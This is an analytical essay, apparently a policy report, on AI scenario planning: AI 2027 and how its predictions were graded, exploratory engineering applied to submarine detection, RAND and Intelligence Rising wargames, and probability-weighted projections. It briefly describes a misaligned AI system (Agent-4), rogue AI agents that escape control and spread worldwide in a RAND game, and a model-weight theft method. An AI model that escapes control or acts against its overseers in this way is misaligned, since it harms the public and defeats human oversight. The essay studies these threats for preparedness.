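The balance between the United States and China in *AI 2027* depends mainly on chips. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. It smuggles in banned Taiwanese chips, buys older ones, and makes its own, which are about three years behind the best. Its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government then starts to merge the country's AI research into a single project, with a huge data centre at a nuclear power station. The merger makes better use of China's chips but adds few new ones. By August 2027 China has 10% of the world's compute and American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%.

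China makes up some of the difference by stealing Agent-2 in February 2027. The scenario describes the theft in enough detail for a security engineer to criticise it. The model is a file of about three terabytes. The thieves use an insider's administrator access to take roughly 4% of it from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in network traffic, and finish in under two hours. OpenBrain notices, and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to improve its security. Russia attempts a similar theft but fails because it has not infiltrated the right places. It steals algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use to it without a major AI project of its own.

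By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. AI now makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25 times as fast as normal, up from 10 times in June. At those speeds, OpenBrain makes 20 to 50 months of normal progress in two months. AI speeds up DeepCent's progress only tenfold, so AI 2027 predicts that the gap will widen. Much of the story's tension comes from the assumption that leads compound, which is disputed.

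For a government outside the two leading countries, the most useful passage in *AI 2027* may be a brief one about Britain. OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as release outside the company. OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 for its own use, so the British government doesn't find out about it. Whatever British officials thought of the scenario's dates, they could have checked the wording of their country's real agreements the day it was published. The scenario also shows a preparedness gap in Washington, where officials agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres only in August 2027, five months after AI has taken over coding.

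### Between a scenario and a forecast

Unlike most scenario planners, the authors were aiming for predictive accuracy, so *AI 2027* is partly a forecast, though one with two endings.

The main benefit of describing one path in detail is that other people can check it. They can measure how far off a claim is if it says China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, while "AI will transform the balance of power" could mean almost anything. When events differ from the scenario, the authors estimate how much faster or slower the world is moving and adjust their expectations about the rest of the scenario.

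The drawback is that readers take the date more seriously than the authors did. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, so he thought the story's central event would probably happen later than it does in the story. A story with the year in its title is also harder to revise than a numerical forecast, which a forecaster can update every few months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), for example, moved their estimates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

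If 2027 passes without the predicted events, some readers will probably dismiss the whole scenario, including the passage about Britain's agreement with OpenBrain, which doesn't depend on the year. A government that treated the date as certain could make the opposite mistake and skip useful projects, such as verification technology, because they wouldn't be ready in time.

The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a story doesn't show which details its authors are confident about or which ones the conclusion depends on. A writer can't say that the government nationalises the company "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot. *AI 2027* addresses this with footnotes, expandable boxes and separate research papers, but a busy minister may read only the story.

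### The track record

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that he had originally meant to continue to AGI. *AI 2027* credits it with predicting chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, and the use of more computing power while a model answers. The story also anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-author Scott Alexander calls his accuracy "eerie" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). But both assessments come from people involved in the later project, and *AI 2027* also concedes that the 2021 story got many things wrong.

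The record of *AI 2027* is easier to examine. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They were grading their own work, though they published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and its result. For each of 15 predictions, they estimated how fast progress was compared with the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

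| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

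The SWE-bench result is worse than it looks because the best score was already 72% when the authors made the prediction. They expected a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the one about AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. They admit that some of these predictions were easy because they were already true when the story came out.

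They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. They got this figure by grouping the predictions into categories and combining the categories. Treating each prediction separately gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. They sensibly preferred the lower figure, even though it makes their own story look less accurate, because they are more uncertain about what a given amount of compute will achieve than about how much compute there will be.

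One result depends heavily on which curve counts as the prediction. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. On this measure, progress was slightly faster than a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model. But the graph they published contained an error, and progress was only 66% as fast as that graph's curve predicted.

By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as the working figure. The increase is hard to interpret because they had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the poor one about SWE-bench. They still found the story's figure for China's share of compute reasonable, and they thought China's lag of about six months was roughly right, although one measure gave four months. However, they saw no sign that China had merged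 its AI projects, and they doubted that the leading American companies had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by then in the story. The story was more accurate about the gap between the countries than about how their governments and companies would respond to it.

The speed of AI research was one of the measures furthest behind schedule in August. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the story. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should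 they be?* (2026), the company redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Data on how OpenAI staff work with AI points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this data to find that the length of real tasks AI could complete there grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implies. So a planner who tracks research speed at Anthropic will think the world is ahead of the scenario, while one who tracks everyday work at OpenAI will think it is behind.

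None of these grades covers the steps that matter most to governments, because the scenario places the theft of Agent-2, the automation of research and the misaligned Agent-4 in 2027. Some of these steps may never get a clear grade. One reader commented beneath *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that claims about whether a model is aligned cannot be graded the way test scores can.

### A story that recommends a policy

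In July 2026 the AI Futures Project used the same form again, this time to describe what it thinks governments should do. In *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China act together to delay it until 2040. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, lists the plan's main measures, which include opening AI training and data centres to scientists and inspectors, taxing the income from automation, and giving yearly cash payments to people who lose their jobs.

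A detailed recommendation like Plan A is easier to criticise than a slogan such as "international cooperation on AI", because a critic can point to the year in which they think it goes wrong. One reader of the announcement objected that the plan depends on American leaders adopting the AI safety community's view of the technology by 2028. The reader also asked why the government doesn't simply take over the AI companies, given its existing legal powers and the companies' unpopularity.

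But nobody will be able to grade Plan A as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*. If the two governments never reach an agreement, the plan will not have failed as a prediction, because the AI Futures Project never said they would, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked. The main way to test the plan is therefore to examine its steps. The most demanding step, which caused trouble in the draft, requires each government to be able to verify what the other is doing.

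### Multiplying the steps

A long, detailed story is unlikely to come true exactly as written, even if each step is likely. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening as described, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% per step, it is about 11%. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and one of them, a theft in a particular month, seems far less than 90% likely. Vivid writing can make this easy to overlook, and the AI Futures Project itself warns of the "simulation heuristic", people's tendency to think that events are likelier when they can easily imagine them.

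People who write such stories can reply that the steps are correlated. If AI systems turn out to be excellent at coding, they will probably be good at hacking and research as well. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research is easy to automate and a 20% chance that it is hard. Each step has a 99% chance of happening if it is easy and a 54% chance if it is hard. Every step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 72%.

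This reply works only if the original 90% figures were estimated without considering the rest of the story. *AI 2027* presents each period as a continuation of the one before. A probability estimated in that way already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the ten figures is therefore correct however closely the steps are connected, and the answer is again 35%. One step can also make another less likely. When China steals Agent-2, for instance, OpenBrain improves its security, which reduces the chance of another theft.

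A better reply is that the story is one of many possible futures and need not come true exactly. China could obtain a leading American model in a different month, from a different company, or because somebody published it, and Washington would still face many of the same decisions. The theft in *AI 2027* accounts for only a small part of the probability that China obtains such a model.

Even so, a story in which every step goes the most likely way is not typical. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of going as expected, the chance that exactly one goes differently is about 39%, slightly higher than the chance that none does. A planner can allow for this by changing one step at a time. Without the theft, DeepCent would probably be further behind in October 2027, and the committee would have less reason to keep using a system under suspicion. Britain would still know nothing about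 Agent-3 in May, so the weakness in its agreement would be worth fixing with or without the theft.

The reply also requires more than one sample. The AI Futures Project accepts this and writes scenarios with different starting conditions and branching points. But the two endings of *AI 2027* follow the same events until October 2027, including the theft, and share the American lead and China's shortage of chips up to that point. Comparing them shows the effect of one decision by one company's oversight committee. A government that wants to know what happens if China has plenty of chips, or if DeepCent is ahead, needs a different scenario.

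## Assuming a capability and working out what follows

A planner who wants to know what happens if China has plenty of chips can assume the capability directly, leave the date open and work out the consequences. This is quicker than writing a second long story with that one change, but it gives no evidence that the assumption will ever come true.

### What known science permits

The engineer Eric Drexler, who made molecular nanotechnology widely known in the 1980s, called an early version of this approach "exploratory engineering". *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying that he was exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the consequences of what people do at a particular time. Ordinary engineers design a product in order to make it, but an exploratory engineer, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*,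 designs one to learn what a future manufacturing process could produce.

Drexler's model was the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle. But as Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts, engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure. That was enough to make them confident that a rocket with several stages could reach orbit. Tsiolkovsky's equation shows why the stages matter:

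gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass before burning the fuel ÷ mass after)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a single-stage rocket must weigh 23 times as much before the burn as after it, which leaves about 4% of its launch mass for the engines, tanks and cargo. If two stages each supply half the speed, the ratio for each is 4.8, which leaves about 21% for the stage's own structure and whatever it carries. An engineer could compare these figures with the known strength of aluminium decades before any factory could make the rocket.

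Drexler applied the same reasoning to machines built atom by atom. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a book on nanotechnology, claims that scientists could have analysed such machines forty years earlier, although they could not have built them. Nobody has built them since, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that they could not work. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay in defence of the field, replies that the field's purpose is to determine what people can and cannot build, and that hopes of early products are a distraction. This is a reasonable defence, but the method never gives dates, so although delays can't disprove it, governments can't use it to judge how urgently to act.

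### Where AI differs from rockets

Drexler's method suits some questions about AI well. A planner can calculate how much electricity a data centre needs, how many copies of a model a country's chips can run at once, or how long a thief would need to copy the model over a given connection, because the answers depend on hardware that engineers understand. These questions resemble the "limited yet illuminating range of questions" about physical technology that the Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), which announced a lecture by Drexler, promised to answer.

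It is hard to predict what a model will be able to do. Engineers have no equation for working out from a model's size and training whether it could design a better sonar. Scaling laws relate the compute used in training to a model's performance, but they summarise past measurements and predict overall performance better than particular skills. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed 18 senior figures, most of them from national security. In *AI and International Security*, they propose a bolder rule, that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, will solve any problem on which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. They infer this from the field's history, including image recognition and the board game Go. However, "enough" computing power could mean what next year's data centres will provide, or more chips than the world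 will ever make.

An AI scenario that assumes a capability usually skips the first half of Drexler's method, in which he tried to show that a machine was possible before asking what it would do. Drexler also left out human choices. These are most of the subject for a planner who compares states, and physical laws don't determine them. For example, a government that has just lost its advantage might negotiate or attack.

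### A century of undersea research in ten years

Pruet and colleagues illustrate the approach with undersea sensing, the technology for finding objects under water. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in this field ten times as fast. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress, so by 2040 undersea sensing would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deploys, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires, which implies a retirement date of around 2080.

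The submarines deter a nuclear attack because an enemy cannot find them and so cannot destroy them first. The argument that faster research would weaken this deterrence has several steps, and each needs an assumption.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI makes undersea research ten times as fast | AI speeds up experiments and sea trials as well as thinking |
| Ten years bring a century of progress | The speed-up lasts, and a century's worth of discoveries remains to be made |
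| The discoveries become working sensors | Somebody builds the sensors and spreads them across the oceans in time |
| The sensors find the submarines | AI does not help submarine designers to hide equally well |
| Deterrence weakens | A rival can track nearly all the submarines at once, or governments believe it can |

The tenfold speed is a very strong assumption. Suppose AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work tenfold, while the remaining tenth, such as trials at sea, takes as long as before. Research as a whole then goes about 5.3 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1)), and ten years bring 53 years of progress. If half the work can't go any faster, ten years bring only 18 years of progress. A similar bottleneck slows the fictional OpenBrain, whose many superhuman coders speed up its algorithmic progress only fourfold.

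Exploratory engineering can help with the assumption about remaining discoveries. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and at long range this disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance. Doubling a magnetic sensor's range therefore takes eight times the sensitivity, and increasing it tenfold takes a thousand times. AI research cannot change that ratio. A navy could get around this limit with many sensors, each covering a small area, and Pruet and colleagues mention large distributed systems for detecting submarines. They also report that AI is showing some promise in the search for higher-temperature superconductors, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

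The later steps depend less on science. A navy has to buy the sensors and learn to use them, and many of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed consider this kind of adoption decisive. The example doesn't specify which country's research speeds up. If several countries make the same progress, they may all lose confidence in their submarines or learn to hide them better. If only one does, the gap between it and the others could be enormous. Pruet and colleagues count three NATO countries and Russia among the states that rely on hidden submarines as a central part of deterrence. Britain would be in the worst position, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

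The dates in the example matter less than the speed. The table shows when undersea science would reach the level otherwise expected in 2080.

| Speed of research | Speed-up starts in 2030 | Speed-up starts in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 2035 | 2044 |
| 5 times normal | 2040 | 2048 |
| Twice normal | 2055 | 2060 |

Starting ten years later delays the result by five to nine years, and cutting the speed from ten to two delays it by 16 to 20 years. In every case, the result still arrives while the submarines are due to be in service. Pruet and colleagues say that much of the argument about timing is now between two years and ten, and that both are very short compared with the time security institutions need to change.

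Little evidence supports any particular speed. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. This is also a factor of ten, but it is a company's goal. They contrast it with a warning from Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would lead researchers to keep those theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues find very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. A navy would be unwise to scrap its submarines on this basis, but it could reasonably ask how it would notice that detection was improving and what it would do next.

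### Questions whose answers would change the picture

Pruet and colleagues list twelve technical uncertainties of this kind, grouped by whether the answers affect military force, the resources behind national power, or what governments can find out about each other. Six appear below as questions.

| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| How much will AI speed up militarily important science? | Whether weapons ordered years ahead are still useful when they arrive |
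| How much will AI reduce the resources needed for cyber, chemical or biological attacks? | Whether small groups can do harm that now takes a state |
| How much compute and research does it take to reach an important capability? | Whether only a couple of countries can reach it, or almost anyone |
| How far will the compute for running models shape growth and military strength? | Whether a country with few chips falls behind even if it has good models |
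| Can AI work out secrets from unprotected information? | Whether governments can still rely on classification and security |
| Can AI make major discoveries inside a data centre with few outward signs? | Whether rivals get any warning of a new weapon |

If important capabilities need far more compute than anyone has used so far, Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant. If the capabilities need very little compute, small groups could develop destabilising weapons.

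How suddenly AI improves matters as well as how much. Pruet and colleagues imagine a leading state and a rival that is permanently behind and must decide whether to attack the leader's AI programme or wait. An attack looks worthwhile if p × q × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the leader gets the capability without an attack, q is the chance that an attack prevents it, L is the rival's loss if the leader gets it, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If p is 80% and q is 50%, L has to be more than 2.5 times C. L is probably too small for that if AI improves gradually as resources grow, but it could be enormous if a sudden jump gives the leader a decisive advantage.

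A state that wrongly expects a sudden jump has the same incentive to attack as one that is right. Better public evidence about how AI improves could therefore prevent a war even if it changed nobody's technology. But the inequality also depends on the assumption that the rival will stay behind, because a state that expects to catch up within a year has much less to lose by waiting.

Small differences in compute could also matter suddenly. Pruet and colleagues discuss traps, which are moves that look attractive until a planner thinks far enough ahead. If a rearrangement of military supplies turns out to be a mistake only at the twelfth step, an army whose AI can reliably look ahead eight steps will fall for it. Buying enough chips to look ahead ten steps won't help, but buying enough to look ahead twelve will.

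Two proposed measurements would make capability gaps between states easier to see. National Inference Compute would measure how much useful output a country's AI systems can produce at a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long a government needs to redirect chips to a national purpose in an emergency. A country could score well on the first and badly on the second, for example if private companies own the chips and no law lets the government requisition them.

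British government cryptographers discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret for years until outsiders found it independently. A capable AI system might rediscover a weapons secret in the same way, with no theft for anyone to detect. Protecting documents would not prevent this, because a government cannot stop others from discovering facts about the physical world.

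Pruet and colleagues want AI companies to help answer these questions. This is sensible because the companies have the data, but governments would then depend on firms that profit from the technology to tell them how dangerous it is.

### Officials in an assumed crisis

None of these calculations shows how a government would behave, so researchers also put people in the assumed situation and record their decisions. RAND runs a series of such games called Infinite Potential, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how one works. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation. They act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis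 takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and everything the script doesn't mention stays as it is today.

In the Robot Insurgency game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players must advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Notetakers record which judgements the players struggle with, which capabilities they wish they had, and which plans somebody should have written in advance.

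Smith and colleagues ran this game four times in 2025, and each time the players' main problem was not knowing whom to blame. If China had attacked, the players wanted to treat it as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If the agents were acting on their own, the players wanted China's help to lock down networks, but they could hardly do both. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They said the country lacked, among other things, a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, backups for critical infrastructure, and a back channel to China about rogue AI.

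RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers another American crisis, in which China exploits public anger about AI and job losses and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used RAND's method with senior officials in three European countries. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed its developer and given it money. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, and the officials lost their leverage over the original developer.

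| Game | Number of games | Players | What players said they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, US | 4 | 50 in total: 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts | Fast attribution, targeted shutdowns, backup systems |
| Societal Warfare, US | 7 | Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers | Fast attribution, better links between federal and state officials, joint responses with allies |
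| FlowGPT, in Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | Agreed thresholds for a crisis, a review of cyber defences, independent testing of models |

The American players mostly wanted to know who had attacked them. The Europeans spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that their government had backed the wrong company. A European ministry can act on these findings now, for instance by making public funding conditional on access to information about the model.

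RAND's other reports are less useful for comparing states. RAND has combined the results of 17 games held in Europe or based on European scenarios, so a "European" result didn't necessarily come from European officials. Another report covers 26 games based on five scenarios, including one about energy in Europe and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula. Its summary gives a single set of aims for all five and doesn't separate what South Korea would lack from what a European government would, so the Korean scenario doesn't yet support a claim about a South Korean capability gap.

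### Playing out the race

In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States developed from 2018, the players cause most of the trouble themselves, whereas in RAND's games a crisis arrives from outside. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, typically the United States, China and a company from each. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing what the other teams are doing. A "technology tree" shows which advances depend on which, and dice help settle uncertain results. The most advanced systems on the tree would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

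In the games, teams often stole models or algorithmic secrets, and many players discovered only late that poor security had undone their earlier work. Often, more than one team reached the most advanced AI in the final turn. In quite a few games the losing side attacked the leader to stop it, which is the choice the inequality describes. Governments usually reacted to problems after companies had caused them. Good endings almost always required coordination between competitors, but hurried agreements often collapsed. On this evidence, states lack security against theft, earlier warning of what companies are building, and ways to verify an agreement.

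### How far to trust the results

The findings partly reflect what was written into the scripts. In the Robot Insurgency game, the script hid the attacker's identity, and the players asked for better attribution. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about an AI-enabled biological threat, where the proposals included better biological surveillance. The apparent difference between American and European needs could also come from the scripts, because only the European one included a national champion. Needs that recur across very different scripts are better evidence of capability gaps. One is the need for a source of technical knowledge about AI models that doesn't depend entirely on what their developers choose to share.

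The games are also set up to find gaps. Notetakers look for capabilities that players wish they had, so every game produces a list of them. The length of that list is therefore weak evidence of how badly prepared a country is.

The game Intelligence Rising has a similar problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that governments were too slow. In the version published in 2025, they add that they deliberately made AI progress faster than their median estimates, although they later found that pace surprisingly accurate. They also acknowledge that three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then drew the lessons, and that written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games.

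The choice of players also matters, because a different group could have given different advice from the same script. RAND invited officials whose work involved AI or national security, others who had shown an interest in AI, and people its own AI experts recommended. Of the 17 current or former officials in the Robot Insurgency games, 11 played in the same session. In another session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, who may not know what emergency powers or classified capabilities the government already has. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought it gave a decisive advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response.

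This is a particular problem for claims about China. None of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place there, though eight were entirely online. The teams playing China and its leading company usually acted as one without being told to. The real government and company may behave this way, or British and American players may just imagine that they would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players who portray a country confidently do so accurately.

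RAND's summaries and the Intelligence Rising study report no control group. Without one, it is hard to know whether two hours of role-play reveal more than two hours of ordinary discussion, or whether players change their minds because of the game. The designers of Intelligence Rising have been surveying and interviewing players to measure this, but their published conclusions are based on the facilitators' impressions.

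The designers reply that they are not trying to predict anything. Smith and colleagues doubt that the United States can deal with AGI mainly through laws passed in advance, because nobody knows what form its effects will take. They expect policy to develop through crises, and they use games to discover which factors matter. For that purpose, a varied group of players is useful even if it isn't representative. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the Societal Warfare report, describes preparedness as a discipline that people must practise beforehand, and the games as a source of feedback in a largely speculative field. Because that feedback comes from other participants, a game can show that nobody knows who may order a shutdown without testing whether the shutdown would work.

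Having players cooperate, as they do in RAND's games, may also have advantages. DGAP's *The Use of Games in Strategic Foresight* (2021), a brief from a German foreign policy institute, warns that exercises in which one team plays a hostile outsider can strengthen people's existing ideas about that outsider. It argues that players with a shared goal tend to be more receptive.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the Robot Insurgency game again, and some future players may be able to attribute the attack quickly. If RAND assigned groups at random to play with or without this ability, it would have something close to a control group for measuring how much quick attribution changes the advice to the president. The US government's cyber agencies can test without a game whether it could trace such an attack in time.

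## Whether scenarios need probabilities

A government that works through several scenarios usually finds more gaps than it can afford to close. Suppose a ministry can afford either a reserve fund in case AI suddenly puts many people out of work or a programme that helps hospitals use the AI systems they can already buy. The fund is worth more if AI progress accelerates, and the programme is worth more if progress stalls. Forecasters argue that the ministry can't avoid judging how likely each outcome is. If it pays for the fund, it has treated acceleration as likely enough to justify the cost, even if nobody wrote down a number. Splitting the money equally is also a judgement, because an equal split is the best choice only for some probabilities.

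Judgements about likelihood also affect which scenarios the ministry reads. According to Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues started with 14 parameters that had 47 possible values between them, which gives more than 15 million combinations. They used a computer to reduce these to four scenarios that captured clusters in the forecasts from their expert survey. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios can be no better a guide to the future than those forecasts.

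Convergence Analysis favours scenario planning but concedes the forecasters' main point. A strategy that works in every scenario would be ideal, but most strategies probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, so the planner has to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

Some planners try to get round this by preparing for the worst. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall that American leaders could see the trends behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends might take. They want national security leaders to be ready for disruptive AI even if those leaders don't expect it. This is good advice for a crisis plan, which costs little to write. It works less well for a budget, because a country can imagine more worst cases than it can pay to prevent. Sarma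 and colleagues warn that planners can justify almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Preparation can also do harm, for instance when hasty regulation favours the large companies that can afford to comply.

A scenario's probability limits how much it is worth spending on a measure that helps only in that scenario. The probability times the benefit must be greater than the cost. At a probability of 45%, the benefit must therefore be more than about 2.2 times the cost, and at 5%, more than 20 times.

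### The appliedAI Institute's three projections

*Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), written for European decision-makers by Germany's appliedAI Institute, assigns probabilities to three "projections" for the next 36 months. Its August update gives a plateau a 5% chance, continued progress at the recent pace 50%, and accelerated progress 45%. The projections differ only in how fast the technology improves. In the plateau, AI gets cheaper and more reliable but not much more capable. At the continued pace, AI agents carry out multi-step work under moderate supervision. In the accelerated projection, AI contributes to AI research, and the gains compound.

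The institute then proposes 33 measures and labels each one according to the worlds in which it would be worthwhile.

| Label | Worlds | Number of measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | All three | 20 | Faster public procurement of AI |
| Conditional (95%) | Continued and accelerated | 8 | More European computing capacity |
| P3-only (45%) | Accelerated only | 5 | Emergency revenue if taxes on labour fall quickly |

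The institute can do most of this sorting without the probabilities. If it changed its weights to 30% for a plateau, 50% for continued pace and 20% for acceleration, the same 20 measures would still be worthwhile in every scenario. The probabilities matter for the other 13. The chance of needing one of the last five would fall from 45% to 20%, so its benefit if needed would have to be at least five times its cost to justify it.

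"No regret" is also a generous label, because a measure can be worthwhile in all three worlds and still be a poor use of money if the same money could have achieved more elsewhere. The institute lists a European early warning system, which would monitor AI capabilities and raise the alarm, as conditional on progress continuing or accelerating. That is odd, because Europe would need the system to find out which world it was in.

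The 45% figure is hard to check. The appliedAI Institute tracks four drivers of progress and gives thresholds for each. Acceleration, for example, would mean scores above 95% on the software engineering test SWE-bench and sales of more than 100,000 humanoid robots a year. If AI reached the first threshold but robot makers missed the second, someone would have to judge which projection came closest. The evidence is also uneven. The update is dated August, but its SWE-bench readings are from early 2026. It says in one place that the big American cloud companies will invest over $600 billion in 2026, and in another that they will invest $350 billion or more. A ministry would struggle to explain to its critics why the figure isn't 30%, even if 45% is right.

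### How far apart the forecasts are

People who would rather not give scenarios probabilities can point to how much the experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters put the year at 2047.

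These dates assume that the panel will agree this century, and leave out the 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the median answers together gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050, and moves the even-odds date to the late 2050s. A planner who quoted "2050" without stating that assumption would make the experts sound more confident than they are.

The AI Futures Project instead forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

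| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | A company could do without its human software engineers |
| Assumption behind the dates | The event happens before 2100 | Progress is as fast as is technically feasible |
| Central estimate | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo in early 2026 |
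| Spread | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Brendan Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved his estimate from late 2029 to an earlier date. In August, the group reported that its forecasts had become slightly earlier again, and made clear for the first time that they assume nobody slows AI down, for instance through government intervention.

The different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap between a date of 2028 for one event and 2050 for the other. Both dates could be right, because a company might automate its coding decades before AI outperforms nearly all lawyers and accountants. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead writes that if AI also speeds up hardware research, the Automated Coder is quite unlikely to precede AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by more than five years. Together with his 60%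 for January 2030, this implies something close to the panel's AGI well before 2050, at least if nobody slows progress.

Small disagreements about the present can also move these dates by years. The same update describes a simple model that starts with how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies today. It assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1))

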